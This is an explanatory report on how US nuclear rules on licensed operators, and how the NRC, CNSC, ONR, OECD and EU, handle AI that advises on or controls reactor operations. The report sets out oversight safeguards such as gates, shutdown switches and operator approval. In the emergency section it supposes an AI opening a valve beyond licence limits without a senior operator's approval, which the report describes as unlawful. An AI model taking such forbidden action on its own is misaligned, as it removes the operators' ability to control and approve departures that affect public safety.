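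| Paragraph of 50.54 | Requirement | When a feedwater pump stops |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Only a licensed operator or senior operator may manipulate the controls, apart from supervised trainees and some fuel handling | Nobody else may move the control rods |
| (j) | Other equipment that may affect reactivity or power may be moved only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls | A technician may not cut the turbine's output without the operator's agreement |
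| (k) | A licensed operator or senior operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating | The operator may not leave because software is handling the upset |
| (l) | Only senior operators may direct the licensed activities of operators | The order to reduce power comes from a senior operator |
| (m) | A power reactor needs a minimum crew, with a senior operator in the control room while it runs | A single running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators |

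None of these paragraphs mentions AI. Some of the answers below follow directly from their wording or from long practice, and others are interpretations that the NRC could reject.

### An operator follows AI advice

Suppose an AI diagnoses the lost pump and recommends cutting the turbine's output, and a licensed operator agrees and does it. This is lawful under Section 50.54 because a licensed person operated the equipment. Section 50.54 does not restrict what operators may read or whom they may consult before they act, and crews already take advice from the shift technical adviser. The operator must still follow the plant's procedures and stay within its licence, so an AI's recommendation would not excuse skipping a step.

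The law is less clear if the company orders its crews to do whatever the AI recommends. Paragraph (l) allows only senior operators to direct operators. If nobody on the crew may refuse the AI's advice, the AI is arguably directing the operators, even if its messages appear on the screen as suggestions. The safest arrangement is for the senior operator to give the orders and be free to depart from the AI's recommendations.

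### An operator approves a command that software carries out

If the software prepares a rod insertion of 20 steps and carries it out when the operator presses "approve", it is open to interpretation whether the operator or the software has manipulated the controls.

There is a fairly strong case that an operator who presses an approve button is the one acting on the controls. A conventional switch only sends an electrical signal to the rod drives, and an approve button starts a movement in much the same way. But an operator holding a switch can watch the response and let go, whereas software might continue through all 20 steps after conditions have changed.

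The arrangement is therefore easiest to defend if the operator sees the exact command, can refuse it and can stop it partway through. It is much harder to defend if one button press authorises whatever rod movements the software chooses over the next eight hours, because the operator has then handed over the decision.

If the command goes to the turbine instead, paragraph (j) applies. It requires the operator's knowledge and consent, and approval fits that wording closely. But an operator who approves a command without knowing what it will do has arguably only consented.

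### Software acts alone

Plants already let software and electronics act without an operator's approval. The reactor protection system scrams the reactor, and in many Westinghouse plants an automatic controller can move the rods to keep the coolant temperature in line with the turbine's output. The NRC reviewed these systems as part of the plant's design, and a licensed operator can switch the rod controller to manual. So 50.54 can't mean that a person must start every rod movement.

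Paragraphs (k) and (m) require an operator at the controls and a senior operator in the control room of a running power reactor, however good its software is. A company licensed under these rules would need an exemption to leave the control room empty.

It is unclear whether a learned controller may choose its own rod movements while the operator watches. A supporter could argue that paragraph (i) bars "anyone" without a licence, and that this word does not cover a program. On this reading, the learned controller is treated like any other automatic controller, and the NRC's remaining concern is whether it is safe. An opponent could reply that engineers chose the existing controller's response in advance and operators learn it in training. On the opponent's view, if nobody can predict what the learned controller will do, no licensed person is deciding how the reactor's power changes. This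 argument is stronger for a controller that plans its own response to an upset than for one confined to small movements within fixed limits.

In the Purdue University test, software moved an auxiliary rod in a research reactor. The NRC licenses that reactor, and paragraphs (i) to (l) apply to research reactors too. The legal requirements for the test depended on how the rod was classified. A licensed operator's knowledge and consent would have been enough if the rod counted as other equipment, but the university would have needed the argument about automatic controllers if it counted as one of the controls. In either case, the legal risk was small because the rod had little effect on reactivity and licensed staff ran the facility.

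Reactors that the Department of Energy runs under its own authority, such as NRAD in Idaho, do not need NRC-licensed operators. Developers can therefore test AI control there without settling these points, but would have to settle them before selling the same system to a commercial plant.

### Who answers for an error

Suppose an AI trained on faulty data recommends isolating the wrong steam generator, and an operator approves it. The NRC would look first to the plant's licence holder, which is responsible for the equipment it installs, its procedures and its crew's training. The licence holder may recover money from its supplier under a contract, but it can't transfer its duties to the supplier.

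An operator who wrongly approves a command could lose their licence, but not simply because of the error. An operator who checked the readings and made an honest mistake has not committed a wilful violation. One who routinely approved commands without checking them would be at greater risk, because the NRC could treat that as hazardous conduct. The law does not specify what share of faulty commands an approver must catch.

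The AI's supplier has fewer duties to the NRC. The agency's rules on deliberate misconduct cover contractors and their employees, but an honest mistake in the training data would not violate them. Suppliers of safety-related equipment must also report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. That duty generally does not apply if the owner classes the AI as nonsafety, so the owner should then write a similar duty into the contract.

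Under the Price-Anderson Act, the industry's insurance and pooled funds would compensate people outside the plant. They cover whoever is legally liable for a nuclear accident, including a supplier, so the same money would be available whether a court blamed the operator, the company or the programmers.

### Breaking the rules in an emergency

Paragraph (x) of 50.54 lets a company depart from a licence condition or from its technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, only in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect the public, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would protect people equally well. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand.

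Suppose the technical specifications forbid opening a certain valve at high pressure, but opening it is the only way left to cool the core. An AI may find this solution first and recommend it. But if the AI opens the valve itself, the company has departed from its licence without the required approval, even if the action saves the core. This is close to settled law, because the regulation specifies who must approve such a departure.

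Designers should make the software stop at the licence limits and prompt a licensed operator for a decision. The reactor protection system can scram the reactor without an operator's decision because automatic scrams are already part of the licensed design.

### Why the grid may not set the reactor's power

The NRC uses "load following" to mean that a plant automatically changes its output to match expected demand in response to outside instructions or signals. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a review of the new rules by the law firm K&L Gates, confirms that 50.54 does not currently allow it.

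Section 50.54 doesn't mention load following, but the bar on load following directed by a grid dispatcher's signal appears to come from paragraphs (i) and (j). If the signal moved the control rods, someone without a licence would in effect be working the controls. If it moved the turbine valves instead, reactor power would change in response, and no operator would have consented to that particular change. An operator might consent in advance to any change within a range, but the NRC's position doesn't allow that.

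The NRC's draft rules for microreactors support this explanation. They include a rule similar to paragraph (j) that does not apply during load following, an exception that would be unnecessary if the rule were compatible with load following.

Plants can change their output to suit the grid if operators make the changes. The Columbia plant in Washington State has long reduced power when the regional grid has too much electricity, and its own crew makes each change. An AI could forecast demand and propose the day's schedule for operators to carry out. Connecting the AI to the grid so that its forecast adjusted the turbine without them would be prohibited.

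A harder case is an AI at the plant that sets the power from its own forecast, without outside instruction. This arrangement may fall outside the NRC's definition of load following, but the company would still need to explain how a licensed operator consented to each change. According to K&L Gates, in April 2025 the NRC listed guidance on load following for existing types of licence as a possible future action.

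### Part 53

Since 29 April 2026, companies planning a new reactor have also been able to choose Part 53, a set of rules for all kinds of commercial reactor. It relies more on analysis of each design than on fixed requirements. Existing plants stay under their current rules.

Part 53 replaces the fixed crew numbers with a staffing plan that the applicant must justify by analysis. A company that wants one operator for several reactors no longer needs an exemption from a table written for large plants, but it has to show that one operator can do the work.

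The rules also classify plants by whether operators must act to limit the consequences of an accident. If they must, the plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, and the NRC licenses its operators individually. A self-reliant-mitigation facility does not need operator action for this purpose and can use generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs), who receive their licence as members of a class, without an individual NRC examination.

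The generally licensed reactor operator (GLRO) exists because the Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for anyone who manipulates the controls, even at a reactor whose safety does not depend on its operators, and the NRC cannot waive a statute. Section 107 lets the agency choose the form of the licence, which is probably the best legal support for a general licence. Critics could object that the section also requires the NRC to determine the qualifications of "such individuals", and that approving a company's examination programme is a weak way to do that.

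Part 53 allows load following if measures are in place to keep demand for power from compromising safe operation. An outside signal could therefore change the output of a reactor licensed under Part 53, which 50.54 would not allow.

### Proposed Part 57

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed further rules for the smallest and least hazardous reactors, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). A qualifying reactor would have to keep the dose at the site boundary within 1 rem in an accident, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. That is about three years of natural background radiation in the United States. The reactor could also hold no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material.

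The same dose limit would determine what kind of operator the plant needs. If operators must act to keep the dose within 1 rem, the plant is operator-dependent and the NRC licenses each of them. If the design stays within the limit without operator action, the plant is operator-independent and can use GLROs.

| | Part 55 today | Part 57, operator-dependent plant | Part 57, operator-independent plant |
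|---|---|---|---|
| How a person gets the licence | Applies to the NRC | Applies to the NRC | Takes a job that may involve the controls and meets the conditions |
| Initial examination | Written examination and operating test in a form the NRC prescribes | Company proposes the method; NRC reviews each examination and decides on the licence | Company gives the examination under a programme the NRC has approved |
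| Training programme | Systematic, with NRC oversight | NRC approves it | NRC inspects it but does not approve it |
| Medical examination | Every two years | Every two years | Not required for the licence |
| How the NRC knows who the operators are | Individual licence | Individual licence | Yearly list from the company |

GLROs would still have to understand the reactor's data, judge whether equipment is fit for service, send out maintenance workers, carry out the emergency plan and shut the reactor down if necessary. Their company would also have to ensure that the plant never comes to rely on them to stay within the dose limit.

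An AI could complicate this classification. Suppose a reactor needs its drums turned within ten minutes of a fault, and software does it instead of a person. The plant needs no operator action, so on a literal reading it is operator-independent, but its safety depends on the software. The software would probably count as safety-related, because the accident analysis relies on it. However, Part 57 would let applicants propose their own definition of "safety-related" if their safety analysis supports it. The NRC's reviewers would need to make sure that a company could not replace the operator with software and then exempt the software from the strictest rules.

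### What the NRC means by autonomous

The proposed definition of autonomous operation is narrower than the usual meaning. It would require a reactor to run and stay safe "without reliance on human intervention, external command, or active control system input", including during upsets and accidents.

An AI that turns control drums is an active control system. Under a literal reading of the definition, a reactor that depends on such an AI is not autonomous, even if no person ever operates it. The definition fits a reactor that regulates itself through physics alone. The wording may be looser than the NRC intended, and an applicant could propose a different definition. But the current draft gives little support to a company seeking approval for AI control as a form of autonomy.

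The definition also authorises nothing by itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it as a way for applicants to present information about how their reactor performs its functions. Another part of the proposal still bars a company from letting "anyone" without an appropriate licence manipulate the controls. Part 57 therefore repeats the Part 50 wording that leaves a learned controller's position unclear.

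Remote operation is more straightforward. The proposal defines it as command and control from outside the site boundary, and a control room as a place inside or outside that boundary. A licensed person could therefore run a reactor from another state. The proposal also covers sites without any staff, which would have to inventory certain more highly enriched fuel at least every six months. Remote monitoring is a separate term for watching a plant's data without acting on the reactor.

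The proposal makes a less obvious change to the rule on other equipment. Paragraph (j) now requires a licensed operator to know of and consent to any action that may affect reactivity or power. Part 57 would allow the action without that knowledge or consent, as long as a licensed person was monitoring plant conditions. Software that controls a microreactor's turbine or coolant pumps could benefit more from this change than from the definition of autonomy.

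### Load following under Part 57

The proposal would allow load following if at least one of three safeguards could immediately refuse a demand that might threaten safe operation or that the plant's equipment could not meet. It would also suspend the monitoring rule for other equipment during load following.

Suppose the grid sends a faulty signal for 115 per cent of full power, and the reactor protection system is set to scram at 109 per cent.

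| Permitted safeguard | How it could handle the signal |
|---|---|
| Automatic protection with stricter limits than the safety analysis relies on | Acts at, say, 103 per cent, before the main scram setting |
| Automated control system | Rejects any demand above 100 per cent |
| GLRO, operator or senior operator | Sees the demand and refuses it |

A company would need only one of these, so it could choose the automated control system and have no person watching for bad demands. The paragraph doesn't require that system to be separate from the software that follows the grid, so one AI might do both jobs. If it misread the power as 80 per cent, it could accept a demand it should refuse. Other safety rules and the reactor protection system would still be in place, but a careful owner would also choose the stricter automatic limits.

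### Emergency authority under Part 57

Part 57 would keep the emergency powers in paragraphs (x) and (y) and extend them to GLROs. A GLRO or senior operator would have to approve any departure from the plant's licence in advance, and the company would have to report a departure from the technical specifications within an hour.

The NRC does not expect generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs) to influence the outcome of an accident at an operator-independent plant. It gives them this authority anyway because it cannot predict every emergency, and someone must be available when the rules do not fit the situation. The proposal also requires that GLROs be able to assess the plant's condition and start a manual shutdown immediately.

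A fleet with one remote operator could have difficulty if a storm cut the communication link to a reactor. Nobody could approve a departure from the licence conditions, so the software there would have to stay within them. The owner could plan for this by sending a GLRO to the site or keeping one within reach, though either would offset some of the savings expected from remote operation.

### Arguments over the new rules

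The NRC's main argument for lighter operator rules is that the risk is lower. If a reactor stays within 1 rem without any help, a mistake by its crew matters less than at a large plant, and requiring the same examinations would add cost for little benefit. The agency estimates that Part 57 as a whole would save the industry and the NRC between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how it discounts future savings. That estimate includes no separate figure for the operator rules.

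This argument depends on the accident analysis. Applicants could choose between a deliberately pessimistic accident and a "maximum credible accident" that leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. Even a plant that needs no help from an operator can be vulnerable to a harmful command from an AI. An analysis limited to equipment failures might miss such a command, such as one that turns all the control drums outwards at once.

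The NRC may also struggle to supervise companies that train and examine their own operators. The agency's *Proposed Part 57* page lists targeted inspections instead of full-time resident inspectors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than normal and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". Checking a few standard training programmes is less work than examining operators one at a time, but it requires inspectors who can recognise a poor programme.

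Commenters raised similar issues about a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, which helps companies reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorised. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor developer Valar Atomics, called traditional licensing slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared it would weaken independent oversight. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements. A company that had tested AI control at a government site could therefore use the results as evidence, but would still need licensed people at a commercial plant.

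Comment totals are a poor guide to public opinion on these rules. The *NRC Response to Public Comments* (2026) on Part 53 counts 152 separate submissions, but at least 54 came from two people. For Part 57, the NRC specifically asked for views on remote and autonomous operation and accepted comments until 15 June.

### The rules in December 2026

President Trump's order on reforming the NRC set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final Part 57, and the agency had already published the proposal more than two months late. On that day the NRC published two other notices, one on reactors already authorised by other departments and one on a fuel facility in Tennessee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). No final Part 57 appears to have been published by early December, so its provisions on remote operation, GLROs and load following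 are still proposals. A microreactor developer who wants similar flexibility now has to use Part 53 or ask for exemptions.

The NRC has also proposed two broad revisions that would affect existing plants. The July proposal is more than 550 pages long and covers construction, siting, emergency planning and many other topics. None of the 17 main provisions described in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) would change operator licences or control room staffing.

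The September proposal is more relevant because one of its aims is to "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff," as gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. That wording suggests changes to Part 55, such as to how operators qualify, more than to the rules in 50.54 on who must be at the controls. The proposal would apply to large plants as well as new designs, so owners who want AI to take over some of an operator's work should check the detailed text.

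## How regulators assess AI that influences control

The rules on licensed operators determine who may act on an AI's output, but not how reliable that output has to be. The Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* criticizes the NRC for having no regulations designed specifically for AI. That is true, though the existing rules for plant equipment still apply. Regulators are now working out how well those rules fit software that learns from data.

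### The NRC's gap analysis

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its regulations and guidance allow for the use of AI. The Southwest Research Institute, an engineering research organisation in Texas, carried out the analysis. Its October 2024 report covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, according to the NRC. A regulatory guide describes a method that NRC staff already accept for meeting a regulation. A company may use another method if it can show that the method also meets the regulation.

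The institute started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the institute asked whether anyone could use AI within a guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave a reviewer enough guidance to evaluate the AI. The institute then looked for conflicts in the regulations themselves. It flagged 71 guides, fewer than one in seven, and sorted the gaps into eight categories.

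| Gap | What the guides leave unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Whether software may do a task written with a person in mind | Closing a valve |
| Special computations | How to judge a calculation made by machine learning | Predicting when a steam generator will overfill |
| Preoperational and initial testing | Which extra tests an AI needs before a plant starts up | Checking that a rod controller fails safely |
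| Habitability under autonomous operation | Whether a control room must stay fit for people if software runs the plant | Filtering the air after an accident |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Whether software may do routine checks that people do now | Testing a feedwater pump |
| Software for safety-related uses | What to add to existing software guidance | Checking the training data |
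| Radiation safety support | Whether AI may do work reserved for certified staff | Recommending protective measures |
| Training and human factors | What operators must still be able to do themselves | Taking over from the AI |

### Tasks written for people

Regulatory Guide 1.114, on staffing the controls, shows how a guide can imply a manual action. It calls for the operator at the controls to have an "unobstructed view" of the panels so they can respond promptly when an instrument or alarm shows a change. An AI receives the readings as data and doesn't need to see a panel. A reviewer could therefore read the sentence as advice on control room layout or as a requirement that a person monitor the panels. At today's large reactors, a separate regulation settles the question by requiring a licensed operator at the controls.

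Most tasks have no such regulation. According to Nuclear Engineering International, most NRC requirements state that someone must complete an action but do not specify a human role. The agency could often close the gap by rewording a guide, and a company could propose its own method in the meantime.

A technician who tests a feedwater pump may hear a worn bearing or see oil on the floor, while an AI receives only the installed sensors' measurements. The guide does not cover the possible loss of these observations when an AI replaces the technician. An owner who wants to replace the test should list the faults it finds in practice and show that the sensors can detect each one.

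Periodic testing has the most guides of any category, and the NRC has already studied using AI for it. Researchers for the NRC built and evaluated a detector that learns from a component's normal sensor readings and alerts staff to anomalies. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory gave the NRC a report on using similar monitoring to meet the testing rules for safety-related equipment.

### A control room without people

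The habitability guides exist to keep the control room safe for its crew. US design criteria limit the radiation dose to people there to 5 rem over the course of an accident. Regulatory Guide 1.78, on chemical releases, allows operators two minutes to put on breathing equipment after they detect a toxic gas.

Heat, smoke and radiation can damage a computer, but it doesn't need breathing equipment as a person does. The Southwest Research Institute suggested that guidance for highly autonomous plants might focus on protecting equipment rather than people. It also noted that measures that protect people are generally enough to protect critical equipment, so a plant that keeps them should not need separate measures for its computers.

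Relaxing the measures that keep the control room habitable could save money on shielding and air filters, but if gas then made the room uninhabitable, nobody could go in to take over from the AI. An owner could justify the change if the reactor would stay safe without anyone in that room, or if operators elsewhere could do everything necessary over a communication link that would survive the same accident.

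### Conflicts with the regulations

Apart from regulations that assign actions to people, the institute found few that directly conflict with the use of AI. Those few concern calculations of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness, a metal's resistance to cracking. They call for physics-based models, which a neural network trained on past results could not simply replace. This affects plant design more than live control, but a controller's safety limits may come from these calculations.

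The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, so a company can apply without waiting for new rules. This judgement is about whether the existing rules allow AI, not what evidence would persuade a reviewer.

### What the NRC has done since

The NRC discussed the findings at a workshop in September 2024, where companies asked for "regulatory sandboxes" in which they could work through safety-related uses of AI with the agency (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). By February 2025 the NRC was considering more concise requirements for AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

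A working group then compared nine ways to fill the gaps. Dennis (2025) presented its conclusions in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* at that September's workshop. The group's least preferred options were writing new regulations, revising the guides one at a time, relying on industry standards and changing nothing. It preferred guidance, ranging from an informal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide covering all uses of AI. Each part of the agency would choose the kind of guidance that suited its work and start with the uses of AI most likely to arrive soon.

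Guidance is a sensible way to handle equipment monitoring, where the technology is changing quickly, because it is easier to revise than a regulation. It suits control less well because it can describe how to test a learned controller but cannot change who may manipulate the controls. The NRC's AI project plan has a separate task on a framework for AI-enabled autonomous operations (Nuclear Regulatory Commission). Dennis acknowledged that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers have trouble telling whether an application is complete.

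### A practice review of PRO-AID

The NRC and two national laboratories have rehearsed a review, the closest the agency has come to the sandbox that companies wanted. Argonne prepared a mock safety submission for PRO-AID, its fault-diagnosis software, and Sandia National Laboratories developed the method for evaluating it. The software monitored a system that purifies liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes two stages.

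A checklist first establishes whether the submission is ready for review. It grades five subjects (performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability) on four levels. For performance, the lowest level means nobody knows how well the AI works, and the highest requires tests with its actual users and a strong account of its uncertainty.

Reviewers then examined the same five subjects in detail. They asked the applicant how the developers had divided the data between training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when the software removed a faulty sensor. They also asked about the threshold for raising an alarm, the signs that the model needed recalibrating, and how the tool would fit into maintenance procedures.

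The exercise did not determine how accurate the AI must be. Vilim and colleagues say future work should derive the required accuracy from the AI's effect on the safety of the whole system, and they warn that the most accurate model might not produce the safest system. They expected to publish the full report in early 2026, but the agenda for a March symposium, posted on the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page, still lists a draft.

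FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* suggests that the September 2026 workshop dealt largely with the NRC's own use of AI. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said that when plants use AI, the NRC needs to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail". She said the agency was still evaluating where its regulatory approach might need to change. A revised AI strategy was due within months.

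The NRC's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" has made its guidance slightly harder to search. The agency's page on preparing for the technology used the old term on 14 September (NRC) and the new one by 5 November, but the rest of the text was nearly identical. The executive order behind the change, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to alter existing regulations. The new term may still cause confusion because international standards continue to use "artificial intelligence".

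### The Canadian, British and American principles

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. In it, they sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without a person. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and one country's approval of an AI system does not bind the other two.

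| | AI informs a person's decision | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: more freedom to use AI | Region 2: less time to correct a fault |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: people can check the output first, and must do so thoroughly | Region 4: the AI must work, or a more robust system must limit the harm |

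The boundary between regions 3 and 4 depends on whether people can check the output within a reasonable time. An AI that only gives advice could therefore belong in region 4 if operators have too little time to check that advice. In the tube-rupture example, the crew had about three minutes to check the AI's diagnosis and approve the action. If an accident left only 30 seconds, the operator would still be asked to approve the action but could not check much first.

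A failure can also have indirect consequences. The regulators describe an AI that analyses turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip may scram the reactor, and the safety systems operate more often than they should. A reviewer who checked only whether the AI could access the reactor's controls would miss this risk.

The regulators say nobody has a method for quantifying the chance that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone can't provide significant assurance for most AI systems. That may be too pessimistic for a small, fixed network with a narrow task, but for larger systems it supports Bye's view that the safety case should rest on the equipment around the AI. The regulators recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, and placing conventional limits on what the AI can receive and send.

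Regulators also want developers to plan for operators who trust the AI too little or too much. A developer should work out how the operator will know when to step in, how control passes to the operator, and when it can safely return to the AI. For example, if an operator takes over because of a faulty power reading, the AI should not resume control until someone has dealt with the sensor.

The NRC's later work with France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, and GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, is much narrower. The three are developing a method for evaluating software that processes text in nuclear oversight. The American part of the project uses such software to classify written reports of plant events, with experts making the final judgement. A misclassified report could hide a pattern of failures, but the software does not operate equipment, so the project will be of limited help to someone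 reviewing a rod controller.

### The OECD exercise

*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a similar rehearsal that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, ran with regulators, plant licence holders and technology specialists from several countries. Over two workshops, participants studied an AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data, along with a mock case for its safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection.

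The regulators saw considerable value in earlier detection and lower costs, but found the technical justification difficult. They wanted independent checks of the data and tight limits to keep the AI from working outside the conditions it was trained on. For decisions with serious consequences, they did not think an AI's explanation of its output was enough. They preferred defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to an accident. One layer could be fixed rules or a physics model that must corroborate the AI's output. Alternatively, the AI could serve only as a second opinion on a conventional analysis.

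The participants discussed using an AI's output to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits, which they considered an especially demanding use. If a plant normally stays 5 per cent below a limit because its instrument readings are uncertain, an AI that estimates conditions more precisely might allow it to stay 2 per cent below. The owner would gain output, but the plant would have less room for an error by the AI. The participants insisted most firmly on diverse and redundant barriers for this use.

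Their preference is consistent with the three regulators' principles, but it is informed opinion, since the exercise did not measure how many errors a rule or physics check would catch.

The participants also asked whether AI might change a regulator's legal responsibilities by giving it live access to a plant's condition. If the regulator's staff could see a warning that the crew had missed, people might ask after an accident why the staff had not acted.

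### Britain, the European Union and Sweden

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies more on general goals than the NRC does. A plant's owner must show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but may choose how to do so. The owner also appoints the people who control the reactor. The ONR does not license them individually, so Britain has no direct equivalent of the American argument over whether software "manipulates the controls".

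For safety systems that depend on software, the ONR expects evidence of high-quality development and independent confidence-building measures such as testing. For a neural network, the development evidence would be harder to provide, as it is under the American software standards. The ONR also ran a sandbox on nuclear AI and published the results in 2023, before American companies asked the NRC to run one.

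The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components used in running the electricity supply. The Act does not single out nuclear reactors, but it defines safety components to include those whose failure would endanger people, which probably covers an AI that moves control rods. A developer might object that the Act's preamble describes such components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, whereas a reactor can't run without some form of power control. An AI that advises the crew could also qualify if bad advice would endanger people. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but a diagnostic adviser is meant to influence the crew's decisions.

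Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert showed that awareness is a weak safeguard, so a nuclear regulator would still need to know how many errors operators catch. The Act's duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

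Sweden is still mainly gathering information. A research report from its Radiation Safety Authority, SSM (2025), found little guidance on which machine-learning method or data to use for a given nuclear application, and the authority plans to keep monitoring developments. The Canadian and British regulators, like their US counterpart, start from existing nuclear standards, and they do not expect AI-specific ones soon. Fierce Network therefore seems to overstate the difference when it contrasts the United States with "other nuclear powers worldwide" that have updated their rules for AI in plants.

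### Evidence for an adviser and a controller

Two hypothetical systems, an adviser and a controller, show what these approaches would require in practice. The adviser monitors a large plant after a scram and identifies for the crew which steam generator has a ruptured tube. The controller moves the control rods by itself to keep power between 90 and 100 per cent, and a separate gate can block its commands.

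| Subject | Adviser | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | The crew isolates a healthy steam generator | Power leaves its range and the reactor may scram |
| Region in the three-country scheme | 3, if the crew has time to check | 2 if other equipment reliably limits the harm, otherwise 4 |
| Performance tests | Unannounced simulated accidents, including failed sensors and faults that resemble a rupture | Long simulated runs with ageing fuel, stuck sensors and sluggish rods |
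| Tests with people | How many planted errors licensed crews catch, and how long they take | How soon crews notice a fault and take over, and how they hand control back |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Reports that it has no reliable diagnosis | Stops moving the rods and hands over |
| Protection around the AI | Separate instruments for the crew to check | The gate, the reactor protection system and a switch that disconnects the AI |
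| After installation | Comparison with confirmed faults; repeat tests after updates | Records of blocked commands; repeat tests after updates |

Vilim and colleagues recommend working out the accuracy each system needs from the harm its errors could cause. Suppose the safety analysis can tolerate one wrong isolation in 1,000 tube ruptures. The adviser can then be wrong once in 200 cases if crews catch 80 per cent of its errors, but only once in 700 if they catch 30 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 600 representative tests without an error in the first case and 2,100 in the second. A developer who has not measured the catch rate therefore cannot know how many tests to run.

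The controller makes far more decisions, about 5.3 million in ten years at one command a minute. If the owner will accept one bad command reaching the rods in that time, a controller with no gate could be wrong only once in 5.3 million commands. With an independent gate that misses one bad command in 1,000, it could be wrong once in about 5,300, or roughly twice a week. Even if the gate kept the plant safe, operators would soon stop trusting a controller that made errors that often.

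If the adviser includes a language model, its developer also has to show that the model's wording matches the diagnosis. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured framework for evaluating language models in nuclear uses. In the sodium-loop test, GPT-4 named the right sensor but explained its answer poorly, so a reviewer should score the answer and the explanation separately.

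NRC staff might not see the evidence for the adviser before a plant starts using it. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets an owner change a plant without prior approval unless the change meets certain criteria, such as creating the possibility of a malfunction with a result the safety analysis does not cover. An owner could argue that a nonsafety diagnostic screen meets none of these criteria, and NRC inspectors might examine that reasoning only after the screen is in use. The argument would be weaker if the screen changed how crews carried out a credited operator action. The controller would probably need prior approval, because a learned program could move the rods in ways the existing analysis does not cover.
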